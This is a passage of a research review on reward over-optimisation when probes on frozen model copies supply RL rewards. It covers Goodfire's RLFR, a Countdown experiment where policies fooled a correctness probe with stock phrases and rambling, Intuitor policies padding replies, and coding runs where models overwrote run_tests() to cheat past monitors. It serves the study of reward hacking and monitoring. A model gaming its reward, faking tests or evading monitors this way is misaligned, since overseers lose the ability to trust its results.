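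The method often helped a great deal. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model scored the summaries higher than human-written ones 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after training with the new weights. On general instructions, ordinary training made a 1.5-billion-parameter policy worse, from 37.8% to 26.9%, while the new method raised it to 48.6%. But the method didn't improve the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's summaries, and a competing method produced better ones. The researchers also chose every method's settings using the gold score, which developers don't have in ordinary training.

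A frozen probe would supply everything the calculation needs, if developers apply the calculation to the raw score before the sigmoid. But the calculation measures only how sensitive a ranking is to small changes in the probe. If every similar probe makes the same mistake, $\Delta$ can be large even though the ranking is wrong.

### The measured effect of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

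Ono and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on the summarising task. At the smallest weight they tried, 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both ordinary training and their own method. At 0.01, ordinary training reached its best gold score at about 100 nats and then got worse. That best score was still below their method's final score at the same weight, so even perfectly timed early stopping wouldn't have closed the gap. How well the proxy ranks replies during training therefore matters, as well as how far the policy moves.

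*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar slowing effect in experiments where the reward came from the policy's own certainty. A KL penalty moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and slowed the growth of certainty in a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is loose because this kind of reward changes with the policy, while a frozen score does not.

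*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix it. It also mentions recent large training runs that succeeded without any penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which are much safer to optimise than a learned score, so its success doesn't justify dropping the penalty when a probe supplies the reward.

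*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a stronger KL constraint during DPO can make later reward hacking more damaging. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of constraint, then continued with reinforcement learning on the average score of three smaller reward models. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the constraint got stronger.

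This evidence is too weak to justify relaxing a KL constraint. Three numbers fall in that order by chance one time in six. The measure counts only the moments when the proxy's relative gain exceeded the true one, and for most of the training it didn't. The penalty in the second phase also grew with the constraint in the first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a cautious start. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a tight constraint narrowing the range of replies. But the three models had almost the same entropy, a measure of that range, and the paper's proof shows entropy rising as the constraint tightens.

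### A reward model frozen on purpose

Most of these experiments keep the reward model fixed because that is the usual practice. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, froze one deliberately to see how much freezing alone would achieve. They used small grid worlds and simulated robots instead of language models, and built a fault into each reward signal. In one task, a robot arm is meant to reach for a target, but it also gets a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps.

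The researchers first trained a reward model on experience in which the agent could not reach the fault or was very unlikely to find it. They then froze the reward model and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the faulty signal. If the reward model had kept learning, it would have learned to predict the bonus too. Freezing it prevented this, much as using a frozen copy prevents representation drift from affecting the reward.

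In five of the seven tasks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The clearest failure came in a grid world where the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. The true objective always penalises crossing, but the reward signal does so only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was present throughout the reward model's training data and absent half the time afterwards. The frozen model predicted poorly in this new situation, and in nine of ten runs the agent did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

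One of ten runs with a four-legged robot showed exploitation more directly. The policy found errors in the frozen reward model and drove the predicted reward far above what it could actually achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The average over all ten runs hardly showed this. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that a frozen reward model is enough where the early data already capture the true reward and fails where they don't. The same condition applies to a probe fitted only to the starting policy's replies.

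### Averaging several scorers

Developers can average several scorers in the hope that a reply which fools one won't fool the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this can help. Suppose that $J$ judges make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have an average correlation of $\rho$. Averaging the judges then reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

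$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above 2. In a test, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Measuring disagreement between judges can't replace an outside check. If three judges all score a reply 0.3 too high because of an invented citation, their scores agree, and they are exactly what they would be if the reply really were 0.3 better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that the judges' scores alone can't identify an error the judges share.

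In one experiment, five judges chose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores made the chosen answers' scores much less inflated than using a single judge, but raised the share of correct choices by only about 3 percentage points. The model writing the answers solved just 3% of the problems, so the size of this gain may not carry over to stronger models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that under ideal conditions, where the judges have no bias, the loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of judges $n$ grows. Flaws that the judges share limit this improvement.

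Averaging has not prevented over-optimisation in training either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from the average verdict of four evaluators: itself and three frozen models from other families. Its accuracy in school mathematics improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward continued to rise. Ono and colleagues had a worse result with an ensemble of three reward models that lowered the reward when its members disagreed. On the summarising task, their 1-billion-parameter policy started at 15.7% and ended at 6.1%, and larger reward models didn't help.

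Several probes on one frozen copy would probably gain less than these ensembles, because they all read the same activations. Earlier work cited in *UMM-RM* (2025) points in this direction. It found ensembles of linear scorers less effective against reward hacking than ensembles that used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable parts to a network's layers. Probes on different frozen models would be a better choice than many probes on one.

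### Retraining the reward model

Retraining deals more directly with unfamiliar replies, because the new reward model learns from what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

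This is the same as adding up $k$ short runs, each stopped before the decline has gone far. In the earlier example, optimising against a single proxy has erased the whole gain in gold score by $d = 12.2$, while four rounds over the same total distance would leave a gold score of about 6.8. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

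The benefits in practice look more limited. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round they collected new comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. With one round, the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance if each round restarted from the original policy. But most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

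Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original weights each round worked best. Averaging the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one, at least when the models were small. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky, because a policy that had over-optimised was hard to repair. In one version, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the policy was training on newer reward models by then.

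Developers can retrain a frozen monitor without updating the frozen copy. They label some of the policy's recent replies, run them through the frozen copy and refit only the probe. The new labels change the score of a given reply between rounds, but drift in the policy's activations still can't affect it. Refitting a linear probe takes very little compute, so most of the work is checking the new replies. Refitting won't supply facts that the copy lacks, and it can only correct exploits that someone has noticed and labelled.

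### What carries over to a frozen probe

A probe differs from these reward models mainly in having far fewer trainable parameters. A linear probe typically has a few thousand, whereas the smallest proxy of Gao and colleagues had 3 million. Their finding that larger proxies are more resistant to over-optimisation doesn't necessarily mean that a probe would be the least resistant of all. Their small proxies were small networks throughout, so they had poor features as well as few weights, whereas a probe uses the features of a full-sized model.

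A closer comparison would be a large reward model with only its last layer trained. None of these experiments varied the number of trainable weights while keeping the rest of the network the same, so their size results don't show whether a probe would behave like a small reward model or a large one. The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons may also not apply to probes, since a linear probe needs to learn much less.

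Prasad and colleagues are probably right that a small classifier has fewer wrong ways to fit its labels, but it may still learn a simple feature that tends to accompany the right answer. In the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, smaller models relied more heavily on length, and the researchers suggest that limited capacity pushes a model towards simple features. Those experiments used whole language models, so they are only suggestive about probes, but they point in the opposite direction from Goodfire's argument.

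Length and format can distort a probe's scores, as confident wording can, if they correlate with truth in the labelled data. Neither better features nor a smaller probe removes this confound.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how far a policy can exploit such a confound when the score has almost nothing to overfit. The experiment trained a model for legal reasoning on a fixed score that rewarded surface features, including citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored replies, this proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. The experimenters chose a bad proxy on purpose, and a probe for false claims should track the truth much better than a citation count. But to the extent that the probe also responds to citations, a policy can raise the probe's score by adding more.

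## Three experiments in which a frozen copy gave the reward

Very few experiments have rewarded a language model with a score from an older copy of itself. Goodfire trained a policy this way, and it made fewer factual errors afterward. In a Stanford course project, a policy learned to write wrong answers that received almost perfect scores from a probe, though the copy used for scoring was only partly frozen. A third experiment used a confidence score instead of a probe. Its policy exploited a fixed copy within about 100 updates but did not exploit a scorer that changed along with the policy.

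### Goodfire's reward for corrections

Prasad and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They gave Gemma 3 12B about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Each answer contained about 65 checkable claims. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims and checked each one twice with web search. A verdict stood only if both checks agreed. Gemini found no support for about 23% of the claims, which the researchers count as hallucinations.

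They then showed Gemma each false claim and asked it to stand by the claim, retract it or correct it. Untrained Gemma stood by 39% of the false claims. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. Gemini graded these replies too.

The researchers used the labels to train four probes. One marks where each claim starts and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction fixed the error and whether a retraction withdrew the claim. Only the correction and retraction probes supplied the reward, and both had an AUROC of 0.88, below the false-claim probe's 0.94.

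During training, the policy wrote long answers and the probes flagged suspicious claims. For each flagged claim, the policy wrote 32 short replies in a separate context, typically starting with something like "actually, let me check that". The correction or retraction probe scored each reply from the frozen copy's activations, and the original Gemma judged legibility and relevance in words. The reward was roughly the product of these scores, but the detailed rules work more like a series of gates:

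| Reply to a flagged claim | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the exercise itself | 0 |
| Stands by the claim | 0 |
| Correction | Probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction whose replacement isn't specific enough | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | Probe's score minus an adjustable charge, scaled to at most 0.62 |

The penalty on retractions is the weight that Prasad and colleagues kept adjusting to hold the mix near 60% corrections. The reward applied only to these short replies and not to the policy's long answers, so any improvement in the long answers' accuracy is a side effect.

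The reward probes were much smaller than Gemma, but they weren't tiny. Gemma's activation vectors have 3,840 numbers, and the correction probe turns each one into two vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it has nearly 8 million weights. That is more than the smallest reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained the correction probe on about 490,000 graded corrections, so RLFR is a weak test of whether a very small classifier trained on few labels resists exploitation.

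### Where the 58% comes from

With the whole system running, hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. Only a small part of this reduction came from the policy answering more accurately on its own. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from the detailed results of three training runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed at this stage |
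|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy answering without help | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with its corrections left in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting the claims it fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest share of the fall comes from leaving corrections in context. When the probes interrupt the policy as it writes, it inserts a correction or retraction and continues from there. It then avoids mistakes that would have built on the first one, and perhaps becomes more careful in general. These answers also contain fewer claims, 59 on average instead of 64, but that can explain only a little of the fall.

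The last row subtracts losses from gains. The probes caught 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims. The policy fixed 1.2 of these and retracted 1.9, but it also changed 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake, so the net gain was 2.2.

Much of this reduction did not require reinforcement learning. Untrained Gemma, with the same probes and its own corrections left in the text, reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so training on the frozen copy's score accounts for a little under half of the full reduction. The policy also wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim, and the reward probes chose one. Without this selection, the total reduction was slightly smaller, at about 57%.

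The success rate of the short replies is better evidence about the reward, because the probes scored those replies. Among false claims that the probes caught, the share that the policy fixed rose from 4% before training to 17% after, and the share it correctly retracted rose from 13% to 36%. Gemini graded these replies using web search, without the probes. A policy that had only learned to fool the probes would not have improved like this, so the training taught the intended skill, at least according to Gemini's grades.

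### Signs of exploitation in RLFR

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the trained policy was reducing its hallucinations by saying less. Without help, it made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original's, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

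The researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations. When the probes picked the best of 32 replies, the policy fixed 23% of the caught claims whether the probes read its activations or the frozen copy's. It retracted 32% in one case and 33% in the other. This matters mainly for whether developers can use the probes as a check after training.

After 60 updates, the policy correctly retracted 50% of the caught claims but fixed only 3%, fewer than before training, because retracting was an easier way to earn reward. The penalty on retractions then pushed it towards corrections, and by update 96 it was fixing 10% and retracting 21%. The final mix of corrections and retractions therefore depended heavily on this penalty, which is unrelated to the probe.

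Between updates 300 and 360, the combined success rate fell from 56% to 52%, and the number of false claims in unaided answers rose from 15.6 to 15.8. Success fell and false claims rose in all three runs. This could be the start of over-optimisation, or it could be harmless, since the policy was still shifting from retractions to corrections, which are harder. That shift would explain the lower success rate, but not the slight rise in false claims. A curve of the probe's score over the same updates would help distinguish these explanations, but Prasad and colleagues don't give one, so readers can't compare the proxy reward with the true reward as they can in the experiments on reward models.

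In one respect, the policy clearly did maximise the reward at the expense of the truth. About one in eight flagged claims was true, and the right response to those is to stand by them. Untrained Gemma did so 37% of the time, but standing by a claim always earned 0, and by the end of training the policy did it 0.1% of the time. The rules around the probe caused this, not the probe's reading of the text, and the 58% figure already has the damage subtracted. Still, the result shows that a policy can learn a flaw in the reward almost completely within 360 updates.

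This tendency to doubt everything occasionally ruined an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the policy corrected one detail, then wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then kept retracting its own sentences. Similar failures occurred in about 3% of the answers that had corrections left in the text.

Some of the successful corrections also look like low-risk ways to earn the reward, because they replace a specific falsehood with a safe generality. In one answer, the policy had invented a motorway crash as an example of severe blood loss. It corrected this by saying that severe blood loss usually comes from conditions such as internal bleeding, "not a particular traffic accident on a specific highway". Gemini accepted this as a fix. The correction is true and better than the invention, but a policy could earn a lot of reward this way.

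Training included a KL penalty, but it's hard to say how far the policy moved. On the policy's own answers, the divergence from the original model averaged 0.015 nats per token in true claims and 0.019 in false ones. The lower figure would add up to 15 nats over a 1,000-token answer. But these figures are for the long answers, and the researchers don't report the divergence for the short replies that training rewarded. They also reset the penalty's reference model to the current policy every 192 updates, so about halfway through training the penalty stopped pulling the policy towards the original Gemma.

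### What RLFR leaves open

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and then graded the trained policy. In the terms of the reward-model experiments, Gemini was the gold model and the probes were the proxy. The results are good evidence that the policy didn't exploit differences between the probes and Gemini, but little evidence about whether it exploited errors they share, such as accepting a false correction that agrees with an unreliable website. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which is reassuring, but they give no error rate.

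A bigger gap is that Prasad and colleagues report no training run in which the probes read the policy's live activations. Such a run might have failed, as Goodfire expects, or it might have worked just as well over 360 updates, in which case freezing the copy made no difference. Goodfire's announcement fairly describes the work as "only a first data point".

In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded a policy with Gemma's own written grades, and the policy hallucinated more. They attribute this to Gemma's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, but they lacked the resources to repeat the run with the final method. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the correction probe's training data, which raised the rate of successful corrections by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Both results suggest that the probe's score was a useful training signal, but neither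 experiment tested whether the score had to come from a frozen copy.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project report, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried a more accurate probe on a task where a program can check every answer. Their policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and the task was Countdown. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model has to reach the target using every number once. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11.

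Yeung and Ramaswamy started from two versions of the model. The weaker one had been trained on worked examples and solved about 29% of the puzzles. The stronger one had another 100 updates of reinforcement learning, with the exact checker as its reward, and solved about 55%. They trained a linear probe on the stronger model's activations at the end of its written reasoning, just before the answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

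Then they made the probe's score the whole reward. They trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, and logged the checker's score but didn't train on it.

| Update | Stronger start: probe | Stronger start: checker | Weaker start: probe | Weaker start: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
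| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

When training started from the stronger model, the policy kept its accuracy for about 20 updates before the two scores diverged. They diverged almost immediately when training started from the weaker model, probably because the probe was trained on the stronger model's solutions and the weaker model's were already unlike them.

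The checker's figures probably understate the damage. Yeung and Ramaswamy call them accuracy, but they look like averages that include the 0.1 the checker gives for a wrong but well-formed answer. In a separate test, the final policy from the weaker start solved 7.3% of the puzzles with its first answer. If all its other answers earned 0.1, the average would be 0.166, exactly the last logged value before rounding. In the same test, accuracy from the stronger start fell from 55% to 24%.

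### Stock phrases and rambling

The policies in the two runs learned different exploits for the same probe. The policy from the stronger start learned to ramble, giving many answers in one reply. The policy from the weaker start learned to commit to one answer early, after reasoning full of phrases such as "let me analyze this step by step". Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, it wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84.

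To measure the second exploit, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase appeared in each reply, including "step by step", "therefore" and claims to have verified the result. The stronger starting model used at least three kinds in 15% of its replies, and replies with more kinds were more often right (a correlation of 0.32). The final policy trained from the weaker starting model used at least three kinds in every reply, and the correlation was 0.03.

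They attribute this to the same kind of causal failure described earlier for confident wording. The model had learned from worked examples in which correct solutions tended to have this careful style. The probe had no careful-sounding wrong solutions or plain right ones to help it separate style from correctness, so it learned both together. During training, the policy then kept the careful style but stopped getting the arithmetic right.

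This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Every reply was full of stock phrases, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the quantities hardly varies. The comparison is also between the final policy from the weaker start and the stronger starting model, so some of the difference in style could have existed before training. They don't report a direct test, such as adding the phrases to wrong solutions to see whether the probe's score rises. They suggest training a probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose but didn't try it.

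### A copy that was only partly frozen

Yeung and Ramaswamy describe their scorer as a frozen reference model, but they reloaded it "each round from the latest checkpoint". They don't say how long a round was. If a round was one update, the scorer was almost a live probe with a short delay. Each reload also brought the policy's representation drift into the reward.

The failure therefore isn't clear evidence that a policy can beat a frozen monitor through text alone. Changes in the text, such as the stock phrases and rambling, probably explain most of it, but drift may have contributed. Scoring the final replies with the original copy would have separated the two effects. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that policies penalised by a probe first exploited its existing errors on text and only later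 shifted their representations, so a fully frozen copy might well have failed too.

One result suggests that training may have changed the model internally. Before training on the probe, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. After training, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with the random one. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had partly turned the direction into one that controls the model's answers. But at the highest strength, accuracy was higher with the random direction, and the 8-point difference is less than one and a half standard errors if this test used about 100 replies per condition, as their others did.

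Their general lesson is that a probe gets more dangerous as the policy gets more "gradient access" to it. The phrase is misleading because RLOO uses the probe's score as a plain number, so no gradient passed through the probe in any of their runs. The runs differed in how much the score influenced the reward. That comparison is useful, but the failure happened with the gradient path already blocked.

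The reported KL divergence is also puzzling. For the stronger start it ended at 0.37, and for the weaker start at 0.54. With a fixed scorer whose output lies between 0 and 1, raising the average score from 0.452 to 0.991 takes a divergence of at least

$$0.991 \ln\frac{0.991}{0.452} + 0.009 \ln\frac{0.009}{0.548} \approx 0.74 \text{ nats}$$

which is a sharper form of the bound on score gains. So either 0.37 isn't the divergence of whole replies from the starting policy, or the reloaded scorer itself supplied a good part of the rise. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't explain how they measured it. It may be an average per token, in which case a 200-token reply would be about 74 nats from the start. Or it may be the distance from the most recently reloaded copy, since "reference model" is also the usual name for the model in the KL penalty. The figure rises steadily from zero, which fits a fixed starting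 point better, but this doesn't settle it. In any case, 0.37 is no evidence that a policy can ruin itself while hardly moving.

### Multiplying by an exact check

Yeung and Ramaswamy then multiplied the probe's score by the checker's:

$$r = r_{\text{probe}} \times r_{\text{checker}}$$

A wrong answer now gets a reward of at most 0.1, even if the probe gives it a perfect score. A correct answer that the probe scores at 0.3 gets 0.3. Stock phrases can still raise the reward for a correct answer, but they can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one unless the probe scores the correct one below 0.1.

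They trained the weaker model on this product for 100 updates with the same settings, and it didn't collapse. Its first answer was right 61.1% of the time, against 58.3% for a model trained on the checker alone. The difference isn't significant when they count only one reply per puzzle (p ≈ 0.18), so the probe may have added nothing. The policy also gave 2.3 answers per reply instead of 1.8, which could be a mild form of the rambling.

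This repair works because the checker tests whether the answer is correct, and a developer with an exact checker has little need for a probe. Goodfire's reward is also roughly a product, but its other factors check whether a correction is readable, specific and on topic, so a false correction can pass all of them and keep the probe's full score. The Countdown result doesn't show that multiplying by Goodfire's factors would prevent exploitation, though they block some crude exploits.

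In another variant, the checker supplied the reward and the probe only chose which four of every eight replies to train on. Accuracy was again slightly higher, by 1.5 points, but the difference was again not significant. The average number of answers per reply fell to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as the policy learning to commit early. An average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of the replies contained no answer.

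### A confidence score from a fixed model

The third experiment compared a fixed scorer directly with one that changed during training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with no answer key, using only a model's confidence in the solution as the reward. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the reply:

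$$\text{self-certainty}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.51. The score uses output probabilities rather than a probe on hidden layers, involves no training on labels of right and wrong, and has no upper limit. But like a frozen monitor, a fixed model that computes it gives the same reply the same reward throughout training.

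In Zhao and colleagues' method, the policy normally scores its own replies with its current weights. For comparison, they had the original model score the replies instead, with 224 replies per update in both cases. Around update 100, the policy scored by the original model began to exploit it by adding another problem, one it had already solved, after its answer to the question. Replies suddenly got much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the policy's current weights did the scoring.

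The exploit works because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose the solution has 200 tokens with an average certainty of 15, and the appended problem adds 200 more with an average of 19, because an easy problem with a known solution is very predictable. The average for the whole reply rises to 17, though the original solution hasn't changed. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from how the test extracts a final answer when a reply solves two problems.

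Zhao and colleagues think the other run stayed stable because its reward evolved with the policy. They don't explain the mechanism, but one possibility is that training makes the policy more certain about its ordinary solutions too, so an evolving scorer gives padding less and less of an advantage, while a fixed scorer keeps rewarding it at the same rate. They expect larger training runs to need periodic updates to the scorer or a mixture of fixed and evolving scores, which is nearly the opposite of Goodfire's advice.

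Their own results also show that an evolving scorer isn't reliably safe, because the same sort of exploit appeared with both kinds of scorer. When they applied the original settings to a 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed from the start. Even before the first update, this model tended to solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training with the evolving score made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more replies per problem fixed it.

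They also tried to maximise the evolving score directly, by differentiating it instead of using it only as a number. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the policy-gradient version stayed stable. This supports Goodfire's worry about letting gradients through a live score. It also fits with the other comparison, since blocking the gradient helped and keeping the scorer fixed hurt.

### Why one succeeded and two failed

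Accuracy before training doesn't explain the difference. The Countdown probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and failed within 100 updates, while Goodfire's reward probes had 0.88 and were still useful after 360. (The two figures come from different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable.) The experiments differ in many other ways:

| | RLFR | Countdown probe | Intuitor with a fixed scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
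| Policy | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 or 3 billion |
| Task | Correct or retract a flagged claim | Arithmetic puzzle | Mathematics problem |
| Score | Probes on a frozen copy | Probe on a copy reloaded each round | Confidence of the original model |
| Other parts of the reward | Checks on legibility, topic and specificity, and a charge on retractions | None | None |
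| Acceptable reply if the policy doesn't know the answer | Retraction | None | None |
| Training | 360 updates of 32,768 replies | 100 updates with a batch of 128 | Exploit after about 100 updates of 224 replies |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 by default |
| KL weight | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.005 by default |

The option to retract may be the most important difference. When Goodfire's policy can't produce the right date, it can still retract, and a good retraction gets a reward of up to 0.62, so honest behaviour is always possible and well rewarded. The Countdown policy had no such option. If a small model can't solve a puzzle, it can raise its score only by writing something that looks like a solution. This fits the conclusion of Prasad and colleagues that honest behaviour was easier to learn than evasion, but limits it to tasks with an easy good answer.

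Goodfire's labels were probably also better suited to training. Nearly three quarters of the attempted corrections in the probe's training data missed the error, and good and bad attempts had much the same format, so a probe couldn't separate them by whether they sounded like corrections. On Countdown, style and correctness were correlated, so the probe could rely heavily on style.

The extra checks in Goodfire's reward would have stopped some of the other exploits. Its format rule limits length, and an appended mathematics problem would fail the topic check. The checks would do less against stock phrases, which are short, legible and relevant.

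Which experiment trained its policy hardest depends on the measure. Goodfire's RLFR policy wrote nearly 12 million scored replies, while the Intuitor policy needed only about 22,000 to find its exploit. By that measure RLFR applied far more pressure, but its learning rate was a tenth of the Countdown rate and a thirtieth of Intuitor's default. If all three used optimisers of the common Adam type, which move each weight by roughly the learning rate per update at most, RLFR's weights could move about 0.0004 in 360 updates, against 0.001 on Countdown and 0.003 for Intuitor at the point of the exploit. RLFR may therefore have stopped before its weights moved far enough for the policy to find an exploit, and the small decline in its last 60 updates makes this possibility worth taking seriously.

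Only two of the differences were tested in controlled comparisons. Multiplying the reward by an exact checker's output prevented the collapse on Countdown, with the same start and settings. The fixed confidence score led to an exploit while the evolving one didn't, with the same task and batch size. The three experiments can't separate the effects of Goodfire's larger model, retraction option, extra checks, labels and gentle updates, because Goodfire changed all of these together.

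The value of freezing is uncertain for the same reason. A later Goodfire paper comes closer to the missing comparison. Fel and colleagues trained a policy to avoid harmful replies, using a probe defined as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless examples. When this fixed probe read a frozen copy of the initial policy, the trained policy was less harmful, at the same level of usefulness, than policies trained with probes that the researchers kept updating. This result is encouraging for frozen copies, but the comparison changes both the probe and the copy it reads, so fixing the probe may explain some of the difference.

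## Conditions under which the policy finds an exploit

The differences between Goodfire's experiment and the two that failed suggest claims that experiments could test. A policy should find an exploit more readily if:

- good replies that also score well are hard for it to reach;
- the probe's training data let style, length or topic stand in for the property;
- training moves the replies away from the data on which developers checked the probe;
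- the misbehaviour leaves little trace in the text;
- nothing else in the reward penalises the exploit;
- developers keep the same copy and probe for the whole run, although some evidence points the other way.

Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks in which a program with a loophole gives the main reward, and a monitor penalises or discards replies it flags as cheating. The policy can then gain by exploiting the loophole in ways the monitor misses. None of these studies clearly used a frozen copy, so their findings about text are more likely to apply to frozen monitors than their findings about activations.

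### Two benchmarks on coding problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. If the model defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests, so the model can make any code pass by writing one that checks nothing. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its replies. When trained without a monitor, it discovered the trick within about 100 updates in every run, and the trained models cheated on 79% of the test problems.

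The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor, with three runs of each. The penalty reduced the reward for flagged replies by as much as a correct solution earns. Screening discarded flagged replies, so they had no effect on the update. With perfect labels, the cheating rate was about 0% after penalties and 0.9% after screening. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, cheating became frequent in one of the three penalty runs, and the average across those three runs rose to 15%.

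No run learned to cheat when a linear probe was used for penalties, even though the probe classified only 80% of the replies correctly during training. Screening with the probe failed in one run of three, and screening with a language-model judge failed in two. Across all the monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. However, screening harmed the model's coding less than penalties did. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties.

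Two weaknesses help explain screening's failures. If the monitor discards more than half of the replies, the few cheating replies it misses make up a large part of what remains, and cheating can take over within a few updates. Screening also doesn't discourage related habits. In a larger follow-up, Wong and colleagues screened with perfect labels, and cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. The labels counted a reply as cheating only if its own code failed the real tests, so the policy could keep overwriting the tests whenever its code was correct, and the habit spread.

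The follow-up used ten runs per setting, usually of 400 updates, and its probes read live activations. For the earlier benchmark, the researchers trained the probe on the original model's activations but don't specify which model's activations it read during the policy's training. This time, penalties failed in most runs, both with a probe and with a judge. The most likely reason is the probe's training data. The earlier probe was trained on real examples of this kind of cheating and had an AUROC of 0.99, while the new one was trained on general examples of deception and reached only 0.84 on the coding task.

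One result comes close to testing a frozen monitor. When Wong and colleagues used the probe for screening, the policy's activations didn't drift along the probe's direction, so the same probe on a frozen copy of the original model would have scored the replies much the same. In some runs the policy still cheated, by exploiting errors that the probe had made on text from the start.

### Good answers out of reach

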